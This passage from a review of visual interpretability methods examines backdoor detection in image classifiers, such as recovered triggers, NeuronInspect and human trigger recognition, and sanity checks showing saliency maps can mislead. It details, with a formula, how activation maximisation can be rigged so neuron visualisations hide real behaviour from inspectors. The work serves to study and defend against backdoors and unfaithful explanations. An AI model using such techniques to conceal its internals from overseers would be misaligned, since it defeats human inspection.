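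When each infected network had only one infected label, the test distinguished all six from their clean counterparts. The infected networks had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean ones were below 2. The test was less accurate at identifying which label was infected. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the infected label and 23 clean ones. Wang and colleagues didn't consider this a serious problem, because the clean labels it flagged were unusually easy to reach anyway and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

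### Recovered triggers can look wrong

In four of the six networks, the attack used a white square in the bottom right corner as its trigger. The recovered triggers appeared in the same place and looked roughly similar, though some pixels were missing or had other colours. A person who saw one would have a good idea of what to look for in the training data or in photographs from the camera.

The other two networks came from an earlier study of backdoors. Their triggers were a larger square and a watermark made of text and a symbol. The recovered patterns were in different places and looked nothing like the originals. They were much smaller, at 311 pixels rather than 3,481 for the square and 574 rather than 3,598 for the watermark, but still produced the target label on more than 97.5% of inputs. The search had found a different way to set off the same backdoor, so its picture was misleading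 about the attacker's trigger.

Wang and colleagues therefore compared activations too. They took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most differently to clean and triggered images. In all six networks, the original and recovered triggers both raised the average activation of these neurons to at least three times its normal level. In the network with the large square, the average was 2.1 for clean images, 8.1 with the recovered trigger and 17.1 with the original. The two triggers were more alike in their effect on these neurons than in appearance, but the recovered one had a much weaker effect.

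This difference affected the repair. Removing 30% of the neurons in the layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger, reduced that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original square still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the network nearly safe. Retraining reduced the original square's success rate much further, to 3.7%. Wang and colleagues added the recovered trigger to some training photographs, kept the correct labels and trained the network on them briefly.

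### Turning heatmaps into scores

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) looks for the trace of a backdoor in heatmaps made from clean images. These images contain no trigger to highlight, but the heatmaps, based on the method of Simonyan and colleagues, show which pixels would most increase a label's score if they changed. In the office door network, the heatmap for "manager" might highlight the area around the eyes in everyone's photograph, because glasses there would raise that label's score. The heatmap for "accountant" would vary more from face to face.

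When Huang and colleagues looked at heatmaps for infected networks, those for the target label seemed to be sparse, smooth and persistent. They turned each impression into a number, with low values being suspicious:

- Sparseness is the total amount of highlighting in the heatmap.
- Smoothness compares each pixel with its neighbours and adds up the differences, so a compact patch scores lower than scattered dots.
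- Persistence turns each heatmap into plain black and white and compares the results for different photographs. For two photographs, it counts the pixels that only one of the heatmaps highlights.

The persistence formula becomes a rougher measure with more than two photographs. It counts the pixels highlighted in an odd number of heatmaps, so a pixel highlighted in two of four photographs adds nothing to the count, just like one highlighted in all four.

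NeuronInspect takes a weighted sum of the three numbers and applies the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse. It identified the target label in all 20 infected traffic sign networks that Huang and colleagues tried. Neural Cleanse identified only the correct label in 11 of them, the correct label plus a false one in two, only wrong labels in two, and nothing in five. NeuronInspect also took less than a tenth of the time.

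Huang and colleagues' tables include only two clean networks, with anomaly indices of 1.34 and 1.77. Both are below the threshold of 2, but two networks are little evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm. They also used different weights for digits and traffic signs. If they chose these by seeing what worked on infected networks, a defender with a single suspicious network couldn't do the same.

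The weights matter because none of the three scores is reliable alone. In one infected network, sparseness and smoothness each missed the backdoor, with indices of 1.73 and 1.36. Persistence flagged the target label but also two clean ones. The combined score flagged only the target, with an index of 4.03. A person who saw one unusually compact heatmap among 43 could easily have missed the backdoor or flagged a clean label, as happened with the individual scores.

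Looking at heatmaps was still essential to designing NeuronInspect. Huang and colleagues noticed a pattern in them and wrote formulas for it, so nobody needs to see a heatmap to use the detector. *Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations* (Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski, 2021) presents a web page for designing detectors through visual exploration, built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Users can plant nine types of backdoor in small networks that classify patterns of dots, then explore what happens in each layer. The resulting detector, however, is a numerical measure of how evenly each layer uses its possible states.

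### Tools for backdoors that researchers already know about

Many current visual tools are for studying backdoors rather than finding them. The clearest example is *BackdoorBench*, a free collection of 20 attacks and 32 defences, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used to run 11,492 tests of an attack against a defence. Many of its 18 analysis tools are familiar, including t-SNE and UMAP plots, Grad-CAM heatmaps, activation maximisation and galleries of the images that activate a neuron most. Others draw confusion matrices or measure image quality.

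BackdoorBench's documentation, *Analysis Tools*, lists which data each tool accepts. Two tools, which chart each neuron's average activation and how much the trigger changes it, work only with backdoored data. The image gallery puts a red title above the poisoned images. All the tools that need a data set use the poisoned training set by default. The user therefore already knows that there is a backdoor and which inputs contain the trigger, both of which a defender wants to find out.

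The tools can help researchers explain surprising results. Wu and colleagues found that some defences worked better when more of the training data had been poisoned, although one might expect this to make a backdoor harder to remove. One such defence trains the network a little more on clean images. A chart of neuron activations showed that this extra training barely changed how a network with 5% poisoned training data responded to triggered images, but considerably changed the response of one with 10%.

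Their explanation is that the first network already fitted the clean images so well that there was little left to adjust. To check this, they measured accuracy on the clean images used for the extra training, and found 99% for the first network and 92% for the second. They used the chart to decide where to look, and the accuracy figures make their explanation plausible but don't prove it.

In another case, a simple count explained a defence's results more clearly than plots did. The defence, ABL, tries to isolate poisoned images early in training, because networks often learn them unusually fast. Wu and colleagues drew t-SNE plots of its effect on two networks. Of the 500 images that ABL set aside, none were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, and all were when it was 10%.

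The program also turns the gallery of top images into a measurement. Given equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, it finds the images that activate each neuron most and calculates the share that are poisoned. A layer's score is the highest share among its neurons. Across three network designs, these scores closely matched how well the attacks worked. The score is a good research tool, but a defender couldn't calculate it without poisoned images.

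### Can people recognise a trigger from a picture?

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can find a backdoor by looking. They planted 12 backdoors, or trojans, in a ResNet50 image classifier. Because they knew the right answers, they could count how often people found the backdoors.

There were three types of backdoor, with four of each. Patch trojans responded to a small picture inserted into the photograph, such as a smiley emoji, which produced the label "bullfrog". Style trojans responded to the texture of the whole image, such as wood grain or jaguar fur. Natural feature trojans responded to an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork, which made the network more likely to label the image "cicada".

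Casper and colleagues first tested 16 tools that make heatmaps, using only the patch trojans. They applied the tools to images that already contained the trigger, an advantage that a real defender wouldn't have. They calculated how closely each heatmap matched the pixels that the patch covered, rather than showing the heatmaps to people. For comparison they used an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without any information about the network.

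Most of the tools did not beat the edge detector on average. Five did somewhat better, but only occlusion, the sliding grey square test of Zeiler and Fergus, did so consistently. It seems significant that occlusion changes the input, though some of the other tools do too. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has difficulty with very small or very large features.

They then tested tools that create images from scratch. This is closer to a defender's real situation because no triggered image is needed. Seven of the tools came from earlier work, and they added two of their own. Each tool produced ten images for each backdoor. There were 1,000 participants, 100 for each tool and 100 who saw the images from all nine together. Participants chose which of eight options the images most resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

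No single tool helped people to choose correctly more than half the time on average. The results differed widely between tools:

- TABOR, a descendant of Neural Cleanse, was among the worst. Its images looked essentially like noise. It had originally recovered triggers of a few pixels, but these patches measured 64 by 64.
- Activation maximisation did poorly when it built images from wave patterns, a common way to reduce noise. It was among the best when a small auxiliary network drew the images and the target was the output neuron for the infected label.
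- Two related tools that use an image generator to create patches that fool the classifier were also among the best. One of them was new.
- The other new tool, SNAFUE, looks through 265,457 pieces of real photographs for those whose activations resemble those of the artificial patches. It did about as well as the generators, and its pictures show real things that people can name.

No method worked reliably for the style trojans. Showing people the images from all nine tools gave the best overall result, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with the image and text model CLIP, but people did better.

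Casper and colleagues found the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the infected label and made an image for each. These images helped people less than images for the output neuron. The researchers say this is probably because a network recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and because many of the ten had little to do with the trigger.

The scores may overstate or understate what a defender could do. The eight options made the task easier, since someone might pick "clownfish" for a vague orange blob but not think of a clownfish without the list. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors tend to be strong associations and may be easier to find than accidental faults. On the other hand, the participants were members of the public who saw only pictures. An expert could have tested a guess by pasting a clownfish into a photograph and checking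 the network's output.

The study also measured recognition rather than detection, because every set of images came from a label with a backdoor. A defender checking 1,000 labels would need to know how often someone would see a convincing trigger in the images for a clean label, which the results can't show.

### When the traces don't separate

Activation clustering was nearly perfect in Chen and colleagues' tests, but those tests used simple data and triggers that the network had learned very well. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), some attacks leave a trace so subtle that the activations of poisoned and clean inputs don't separate well.

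Activation clustering can fail on networks that nobody has tampered with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies patterns that work like triggers in such networks. The researchers applied the method to sets of images with and without these patterns. Many clean sets had higher silhouette scores than the sets that contained triggers, so no threshold could have separated the two groups. Perhaps these patterns exploit features that the network already uses for the class, in which case there would be no second mechanism to find.

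The position had not changed fundamentally by September 2025, when Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. They consider inspecting activations powerful when poisoned inputs form a coherent group or a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger, but it requires full access to the network and sometimes a small set of trusted data. They found no class of defence that protects against every kind of backdoor, and they say that researchers have not properly tested many defences against attackers who know how those defences work.

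Newer methods mostly respond by improving the statistics rather than the pictures. Some combine weak signals from several layers, and others rescale the activations so small differences between poisoned and clean inputs stand out. People still have a role in the methods surveyed, but usually after software has narrowed the search. Some programs rank training examples by how likely their labels are to be wrong, so a reviewer can start with the most suspect. Abbasi and colleagues recommend using activations to decide which networks need a closer look, guide repairs and provide evidence that investigators can interpret.

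SentiNet, an older method in the survey, combines a picture with a test. For each incoming photograph, it makes a heatmap, cuts out the most strongly highlighted region and pastes that region onto other photographs. If their labels change, the region is probably a trigger. A heatmap that highlights a harmless region by mistake is unlikely to cause a false alarm, because pasting that region probably won't change the other labels. But if the heatmap misses the trigger, SentiNet will miss it too.

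## Do the pictures represent the network faithfully, and do they help people?

Viewers can't tell from a heatmap alone that it has missed a trigger, because it still has a bright region and they can usually think of a reason why that region might matter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, treat this as a problem for the whole field. They warn of the "seductive allure" of visualisation, meaning that a striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate.

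Leavitt and Morcos say that researchers too often assume that a method reflects what the network computes and that the examples shown are typical. Looking at more pictures doesn't help much, because inspecting them by eye takes too long. Checking all 512 neurons in a layer, with nine images each, across five training runs and four settings of the penalty on unnatural images, would mean looking at 92,160 images. At one second per image, that would take more than 25 hours for a single layer. In practice people look at a few, and may pick the striking ones without meaning to. Leavitt and Morcos also compare inspection by eye to a Rorschach test, in which people find what they already believe.

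They don't measure how often any of this misleads researchers, so their case depends on the results of tests on particular kinds of picture.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A network's weights store whatever it learns in training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a heatmap stays the same when random numbers replace the weights, it can't show anything the network has learned. They tested heatmaps this way on several networks, including Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1. They randomised one block of layers after another, from the output back towards the input, and made new heatmaps each time.

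The gradient heatmaps of Simonyan and colleagues changed when the weights were randomized, and so did those from Grad-CAM. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation traces gradients back from the output to the pixels, as Simonyan and colleagues did, but sets negative values to zero along the way. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by one from guided backpropagation to add fine detail, also failed the test.

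Two other popular methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. With both methods, viewers could still make out the shape of a bird after several blocks of the network had lost their learned weights.

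For example, suppose a row of four pixels has values 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and the gradients are 2, 1, −1 and 3 in the trained network and −1, −2, 1 and 0.5 in the random one. Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values gives 0, 0.9, −0.8 and 0 for the trained network and 0, −1.8, 0.8 and 0 for the random one. The signs are opposite, so the pixel that supports the answer in one network counts against it in the other. But a heatmap that ignores signs highlights the middle two pixels in both cases because the other two are black, which means that much of what the viewer recognises comes from the photograph.

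Adebayo and colleagues measured the same effect with rank correlation, which is 1 when two heatmaps rank the pixels identically by importance and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the pixel scores kept their signs, but stayed much higher if the signs were ignored.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so there is nothing sensible to explain. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. They thought an analyst who judged only by eye might mistake the integrated gradients heatmaps from these networks for legitimate ones.

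Some of the heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no network. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this fools people because edges stand out to human viewers, so a heatmap that traces them tends to look reasonable whatever the network does. The results also cast some doubt on the reconstructions of Zeiler and Fergus, from which guided backpropagation developed. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical study that found that both methods partly recover the input image. The sliding grey square that Zeiler and Fergus used as a check doesn't have this weakness, because it measures the effect of hiding part of the photograph.

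*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, even a random network's heatmap may highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore trained networks on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their heatmaps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The researchers saw no reason, on this evidence, to prefer either method.

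The two results are compatible. Guided backpropagation may correctly show which of two objects matters, even if most of the detail it shows within that object comes from the photograph. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that altering the gradients causes the problem, since every method tested that did not alter them was sensitive to random weights.

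Developers of new methods now often run the test themselves. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its heatmaps, which build on wavelets (small wave patterns of different sizes), changed more as the researchers randomised more layers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds the same for an image transformer designed to be interpretable, and suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't establish that, because sensitivity to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, as Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. For example, a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass.

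### Do heatmaps highlight what the network relies on?

In 2019 Lapuschkin and others published a heatmap that became a standard example of what such pictures can reveal. It highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in those pictures than in pictures of the other class, cars, and the network had apparently learned to use it as a shortcut.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the heatmap would look different if the watermark were useless. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the training set. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks.

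Networks trained on images where the watermark helped distinguish cats from dogs did rely on it. Clark and colleagues scored each network by how often it would rank a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, so guessing scores 0.5. The networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on test images like their training images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with an uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both sets of test images.

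A good explanation method should reflect such a large difference in behaviour, but the heatmaps barely did. Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of the method behind the horse example. The watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative during training accounted for 2% to 3%.

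In another experiment, they reversed how the images encoded brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods now gave the area less importance when a watermark was present. Their results seem to have depended largely on the size of the numbers.

Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mostly follow whatever stands out in the test image. The evidence is strong for the five methods they tested, which didn't include Grad-CAM or the sliding square. The heatmaps gave watermarks the most importance for networks that had never seen one, but this may be partly faithful. Those networks' score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared on half of the test images, so the unfamiliar marks probably affected their answers. The near-identical heatmaps for informative and uninformative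 watermarks are much harder to reconcile with faithfulness.

This matters for security because many triggers are conspicuous. A heatmap may highlight a sticker on a stop sign because the sticker has sharp edges and bright colours. SentiNet's pasting test guards against this.

### What activation maximisation leaves out

Activation maximisation has a different weakness because it looks only for the highest activation. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from Huszár, a machine learning researcher, about a neuron that responds to random noise, which looks like television static. The image computed to activate this neuron most strongly may be a plain grey square rather than noise.

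A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows why. The most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But in practice nobody will see that sequence, because real sequences nearly always contain between 45 and 75 heads. Similarly, if each pixel of a noisy image varies around mid-grey, the most likely single image is mid-grey everywhere, though no actual noise looks like that. If the neuron's activation measures how likely an image is under this kind of noise, the plain grey image gets the highest activation, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects blank surfaces.

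Few neurons in a real image classifier are likely to be noise detectors. To find out how far the problem extends, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first built networks whose computed images were deliberately false. In InceptionV1, they gave a neuron that responds to feathers the computed image of one that responds to doughnuts.

The trick uses an extra unit E, trained to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that activation maximisation produces. If F is the activation of the feather neuron, D is that of the doughnut neuron and k is a large constant, the false neuron A can be written as

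A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Suppose that k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives D = 0.5 and F = 8. E is 1, so the first term is max(0, −99.5), or 0, and the second is 8. The neuron's output is therefore 8, the same as the feather neuron's. During activation maximisation E is 0, so the first term is D and the second is 0 unless F exceeds 100. The program therefore makes the image more like a doughnut, which means that activation maximisation acts like the trigger of a backdoor.

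Geirhos and colleagues gave every neuron in the last layer the wrong picture in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make the neurons' pictures show the Mona Lisa. They also manipulated the pictures for a second network, ResNet-50, without using a detector like E. Computed images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation is abnormally high. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't change.

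A company could use such tricks to hide something from an inspector, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be realistic. They were more interested in whether ordinary networks also process photographs and computed images differently. They ran the computed image for each class through an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those from real photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

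The similarity was close to 0 for the first two-thirds of the network. In these layers, a computed image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of flowers are. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

Some of the gap may be harmless. A photograph of a cat usually contains a sofa or a lawn, which a computed image can leave out without misrepresenting the "cat" neuron. But the middle layers respond to parts of objects, so a picture meant to show what the network detects in a cat should produce the same responses to the cat's parts as a photograph does. VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, ought to do better on this check, since it imitates the activations of real images in several layers.

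### Why a perfect picture could still mislead

Even if a program found the exact image that maximises a neuron's activation, the image might reveal little about the neuron's other responses. For example, two neurons might each receive two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

neuron P = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

neuron Q = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

P and Q both have their highest activation, 1, when the two pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so activation maximisation produces the same picture for each. But if only the first pixel is white, P's activation is 0.9 and Q's is 0.1.

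Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose someone knows which images activate a neuron most and least, and what those activations are. For any other image, they can guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. No way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error if all they otherwise know is that the neuron belongs to a neural network. Nor can it guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Exact prediction is possible for neurons too simple to need a picture, such as one with a constant output or a linear one with a single input.

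The proof rules out any way of reading the pictures that is guaranteed to work on every network, but it doesn't show that readings often fail on the networks people use. Viewers also know a lot about photographs, which may help them guess what else a neuron responds to. How well they guess has to be tested by experiment.

### Tests with people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on whether such pictures help people predict activations inside a network. Participants saw images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and images that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

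The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with images from activation maximisation. The images were informative, since people who saw no examples did little better than guess. But participants were right 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also more confident with the photographs, and their correct answers were nearly four seconds faster on average.

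A second experiment with 23 people tested whether how the images were shown mattered. With only one example, accuracy was 65% for a computed image and 73% for a photograph. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't, which surprised the researchers. In the main experiment, neurons chosen for having clear pictures weren't significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

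The photographs had one advantage, which was that they came from the same collection as the two images that participants had to choose between, so a good match could simply be a similar photograph. This is fair if the aim is to predict how a neuron responds to photographs, but it matters more if the aim is to find out which part of a photograph causes the response, for which *Feature Visualization* recommends computed images. In a follow-up, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) report in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, some of the same researchers asked participants to predict how covering part of an image would change a neuron's activation. Computed images helped, but again had little advantage over photographs.

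Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original task on a larger scale, with more than 1,900 online participants, 767 neurons and nine networks. The largest network had 13 times as many weights as InceptionV1, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about a million. Neither more weights nor more training images made neurons easier to understand. Photographs helped participants more than computed images did for every network, and participants did worse on the two newest designs than on InceptionV1.

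Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs, but they were choosing between two extreme images, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images. This fits the proof by Geirhos and colleagues, because someone who knows which images activate a neuron most strongly can infer much less about the middle of its range. Most neurons respond in that middle range to most of the photographs a network processes.

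### Neurons or combinations of neurons?

Poor results could also mean that researchers have been making pictures of the wrong things. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, no set of nine images will look coherent. Colin and colleagues compared single neurons with elements of a learned dictionary, which are combinations of neurons that tend to be active together. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 passed the attention checks and met the other requirements.

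To find a combination for each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and collected the whole layer's activation vectors. They then searched for ten combinations of neurons that, added together in different amounts, would approximately reproduce those vectors. For a neuron that responds to cats and cars, one combination might include neurons for whiskers, and another might include neurons for headlights. They kept the combination that was most often the strongest in the 300 images.

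The task was like the one Borowski and colleagues had used, except that all the examples were photographs. After the first experiment, Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could sometimes succeed without understanding the neuron. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, people could rule out the choice with a monkey in it. In the other two experiments, they therefore tried to match the kinds of things shown in the strongly and weakly activating images. Participants chose correctly this often:

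| Experiment | Network | Single neurons | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched images | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Matched images | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Combinations did better than single neurons every time, and their advantage grew in later layers. Matching the images lowered the score for single neurons by only 2.6 percentage points, so the shortcut probably hadn't inflated earlier results much. But Colin and colleagues say their matching was only partly successful.

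Combinations could be expected to do better than single neurons, since the program selected each combination to represent a common pattern among images that a neuron had grouped together. Given this, the improvement of four to nine points is modest. The results do complicate the finding that newer networks are no easier to understand. ResNet50 and the older VGG16 were about equally interpretable when judged by single neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead when judged by combinations. Comparing networks one neuron at a time may underrate those that spread their features more widely.

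The experiment measures whether people can see what a set of images has in common. A participant could recognise the pattern and still not know what the network does with it. Colin and colleagues checked separately that the combinations affected the networks' answers about as much as the neurons did.

Evidence about practical tasks is less favourable. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which heatmaps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and another in which heatmaps only slightly helped people predict a classifier's output. In the trojan experiment by Casper and colleagues, participants often failed to recognise the trigger.

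### How often researchers run such tests

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining machine learning models. Of these, 33% gave only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing. They found another measure of quality in 58% of the papers and a user study in 22%. Specialists in the relevant subject took part in 23% of those user studies, or about 5% of all the papers.

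Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period and the share with measurements rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. They covered explanations in general, including rules and text, so their results don't show that pictures encourage weaker evidence than other formats do.

Examples that look right are poor evidence that a method is faithful, not only because they are few but also because an unfaithful picture can look right. If a heatmap for "cow" highlights the grass, the method may be wrong, or it may have correctly shown that the network relies on grass. If the heatmap highlights the cow, it may have missed that same reliance. Judging methods by whether their pictures look sensible favours methods that match the viewer's expectations, whereas someone looking for a fault needs pictures that can contradict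 them. User studies that only ask people which explanation they prefer have the same problem.

La Rosa and colleagues found only five quantitative user studies among 67 papers on interactive tools. In 24 papers, the only evaluation was a usage scenario that the tool's creators worked through. Many others described case studies with experts or collected comments from users. Case studies and comments can show that a tool is usable and suggest improvements, but an expert's approval of a tool's explanation does not show that the explanation is correct.

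Testing with people is slow and expensive. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, put the cost of the large experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues at $12,000 and tried to replace the participants with software. Their program compares each of the two candidate photographs with a neuron's top nine images and picks the closer match. It measures resemblance with a separate network designed to approximate human judgements of similarity.

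They checked its choices against those of the human participants. In the earlier layers of ResNet50, agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, where neurons respond to more complex things. Klindt and colleagues therefore used a related score only on an early layer, where combinations of neurons scored as more interpretable than single ones. This partly answers the complaint that inspection doesn't scale, because far more neurons can be scored than people could look at. But the score measures how alike the images are, so it would not detect a picture that is clear but wrong.

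### Using pictures to form hypotheses

Critics of these pictures mostly want researchers to keep using them, but for fewer purposes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend activation maximisation for exploration but not for confirmation. They also advise showing real photographs alongside the computed images, though they note that others have found ways to manipulate which photographs activate a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential, provided it leads to a falsifiable hypothesis, one that some result could prove wrong.

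They illustrate this by improving a bad hypothesis in steps. "Neurons that respond to particular features are the foundation of how networks function" is too vague to test. "If such neurons are important, we should find some" is testable but weak, because the neurons could exist without being important. A better version predicts that removing them will reduce accuracy.

The strongest hypothesis specifies where accuracy should fall and by how much. If the network needs individual curve detectors, removing one should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing a neuron that responds more selectively to curves should reduce it more. If the network instead detects curves with combinations of neurons, removing a combination should reduce accuracy more than removing any one neuron. Researchers would learn something about the network from either result.

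In an earlier, related experiment, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to particular classes. Such neurons are among the easiest to label. The networks still worked with few of them, and some became more accurate. A neuron may therefore have a clear picture without being necessary to the network.

The recommended approach is to test the ideas that pictures suggest. Adding a baseball to an image of a whale, which made the network label it a shark, is a good example of such a test, whereas the AEVis explanation involving the panda's ear was not tested. Accuracy still matters when pictures are used only to suggest ideas. If most of the detail in a heatmap comes from the photograph, the heatmap will mostly suggest ideas about the photograph rather than the network.

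Tools could make hypotheses easier to test. La Rosa and colleagues found that only six of 67 systems fully supported checking a hypothesis as well as exploring. But 20 let users change the input, and 10 let them change something inside the network, for example by switching off a neuron. Most of these tests require changes of this kind.

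## What can be shown when the input is sound, a time series or a table?

Most people can recognise a highlighted ear in a photograph, but a highlighted stretch of a sensor recording means little to them. In *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*, Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023) call time series "non-intelligible" data and say that even experts find most heatmaps of them hard to interpret.

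A heatmap of sound, a time series or a table may highlight the wrong values. Even when it highlights the right ones, it may mean nothing to the person looking at it.

### Do heatmaps find the right part of a time series?

With real recordings, nobody knows for certain which values a heatmap should highlight. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, therefore made 70 artificial data sets. Each example was a grid of 50 features, like readings from 50 sensors, at 50 moments. They filled the grid with noise, waves or other random series. In most of the data sets, they added 1 to every number in a chosen region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The region could be a box in the middle, a box that moved, most of the features at a few moments, or a few features at most of the moments.

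One study tested ten heatmap methods on four types of network, counting only networks that classified more than 95% of examples correctly. Precision was the share of the highlighting that fell on the chosen region, and recall was the share of that region that the heatmap highlighted.

The methods generally found the right moments but not the right features. The heatmaps tended to highlight nearly every feature at an important moment. If 10 of 50 features matter at some moment and the heatmap highlights all 50 equally, its recall for that moment is perfect but its precision is 0.2. For the LSTM, a common design that reads a series one moment at a time, deleting the highlighted values did not clearly hurt accuracy more than deleting random ones.

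The data alone can't explain this failure, because heatmaps picked out the right region when Ismail and colleagues gave the same grids to an ordinary image network. Heatmaps also worked for a convolutional network that received the grid as one long series with a single feature. They failed when the network had to handle several features over time. The researchers don't know the mathematical reason, and warn against simply treating time series as images, which often makes the network less accurate.

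Their remedy is to score moments and features separately. The program blanks out one moment at a time, makes a new heatmap and adds up how much it has changed. For each moment with a large change, it then does the same for each feature, and multiplies the two scores. These are the combined scores for precision and recall on a convolutional network, where higher is better:

| Method | Box in the middle | Moving box |
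|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Deep SHAP (comparison with reference inputs) | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with separate scoring | 0.399 | 0.335 |

The improvement is real but takes much more computation. With 50 moments, the first step needs 50 extra heatmaps, and the second needs up to 50 more for each moment that passes the first.

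The scores also don't quite measure faithfulness, because the researchers knew where they had put the useful information but not which input values each network used. A network can be 95% accurate and still react to features that carry no information, and a heatmap that highlights those features would then be correct.

### Six ways to score a heatmap

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, argue that since people can't easily judge heatmaps of time series by eye, researchers need measurements instead. They propose six:

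| Measure | A heatmap scores well if |
|---|---|
| Sanity | it changes when random numbers replace the network's weights |
| Faithfulness | replacing the highlighted values with average ones lowers the network's confidence |
| Inter-class sensitivity | it looks different for the most likely class and the least likely one |
| Robustness | a tiny change to the input hardly changes it |
| Intra-class stability | it resembles heatmaps for other examples of the class, even if the key events come earlier or later |
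| Localisation | the highlighting falls inside the stretch that a person has labelled |

Only localisation requires human labels. The six scores were nearly uncorrelated, so none could replace the others.

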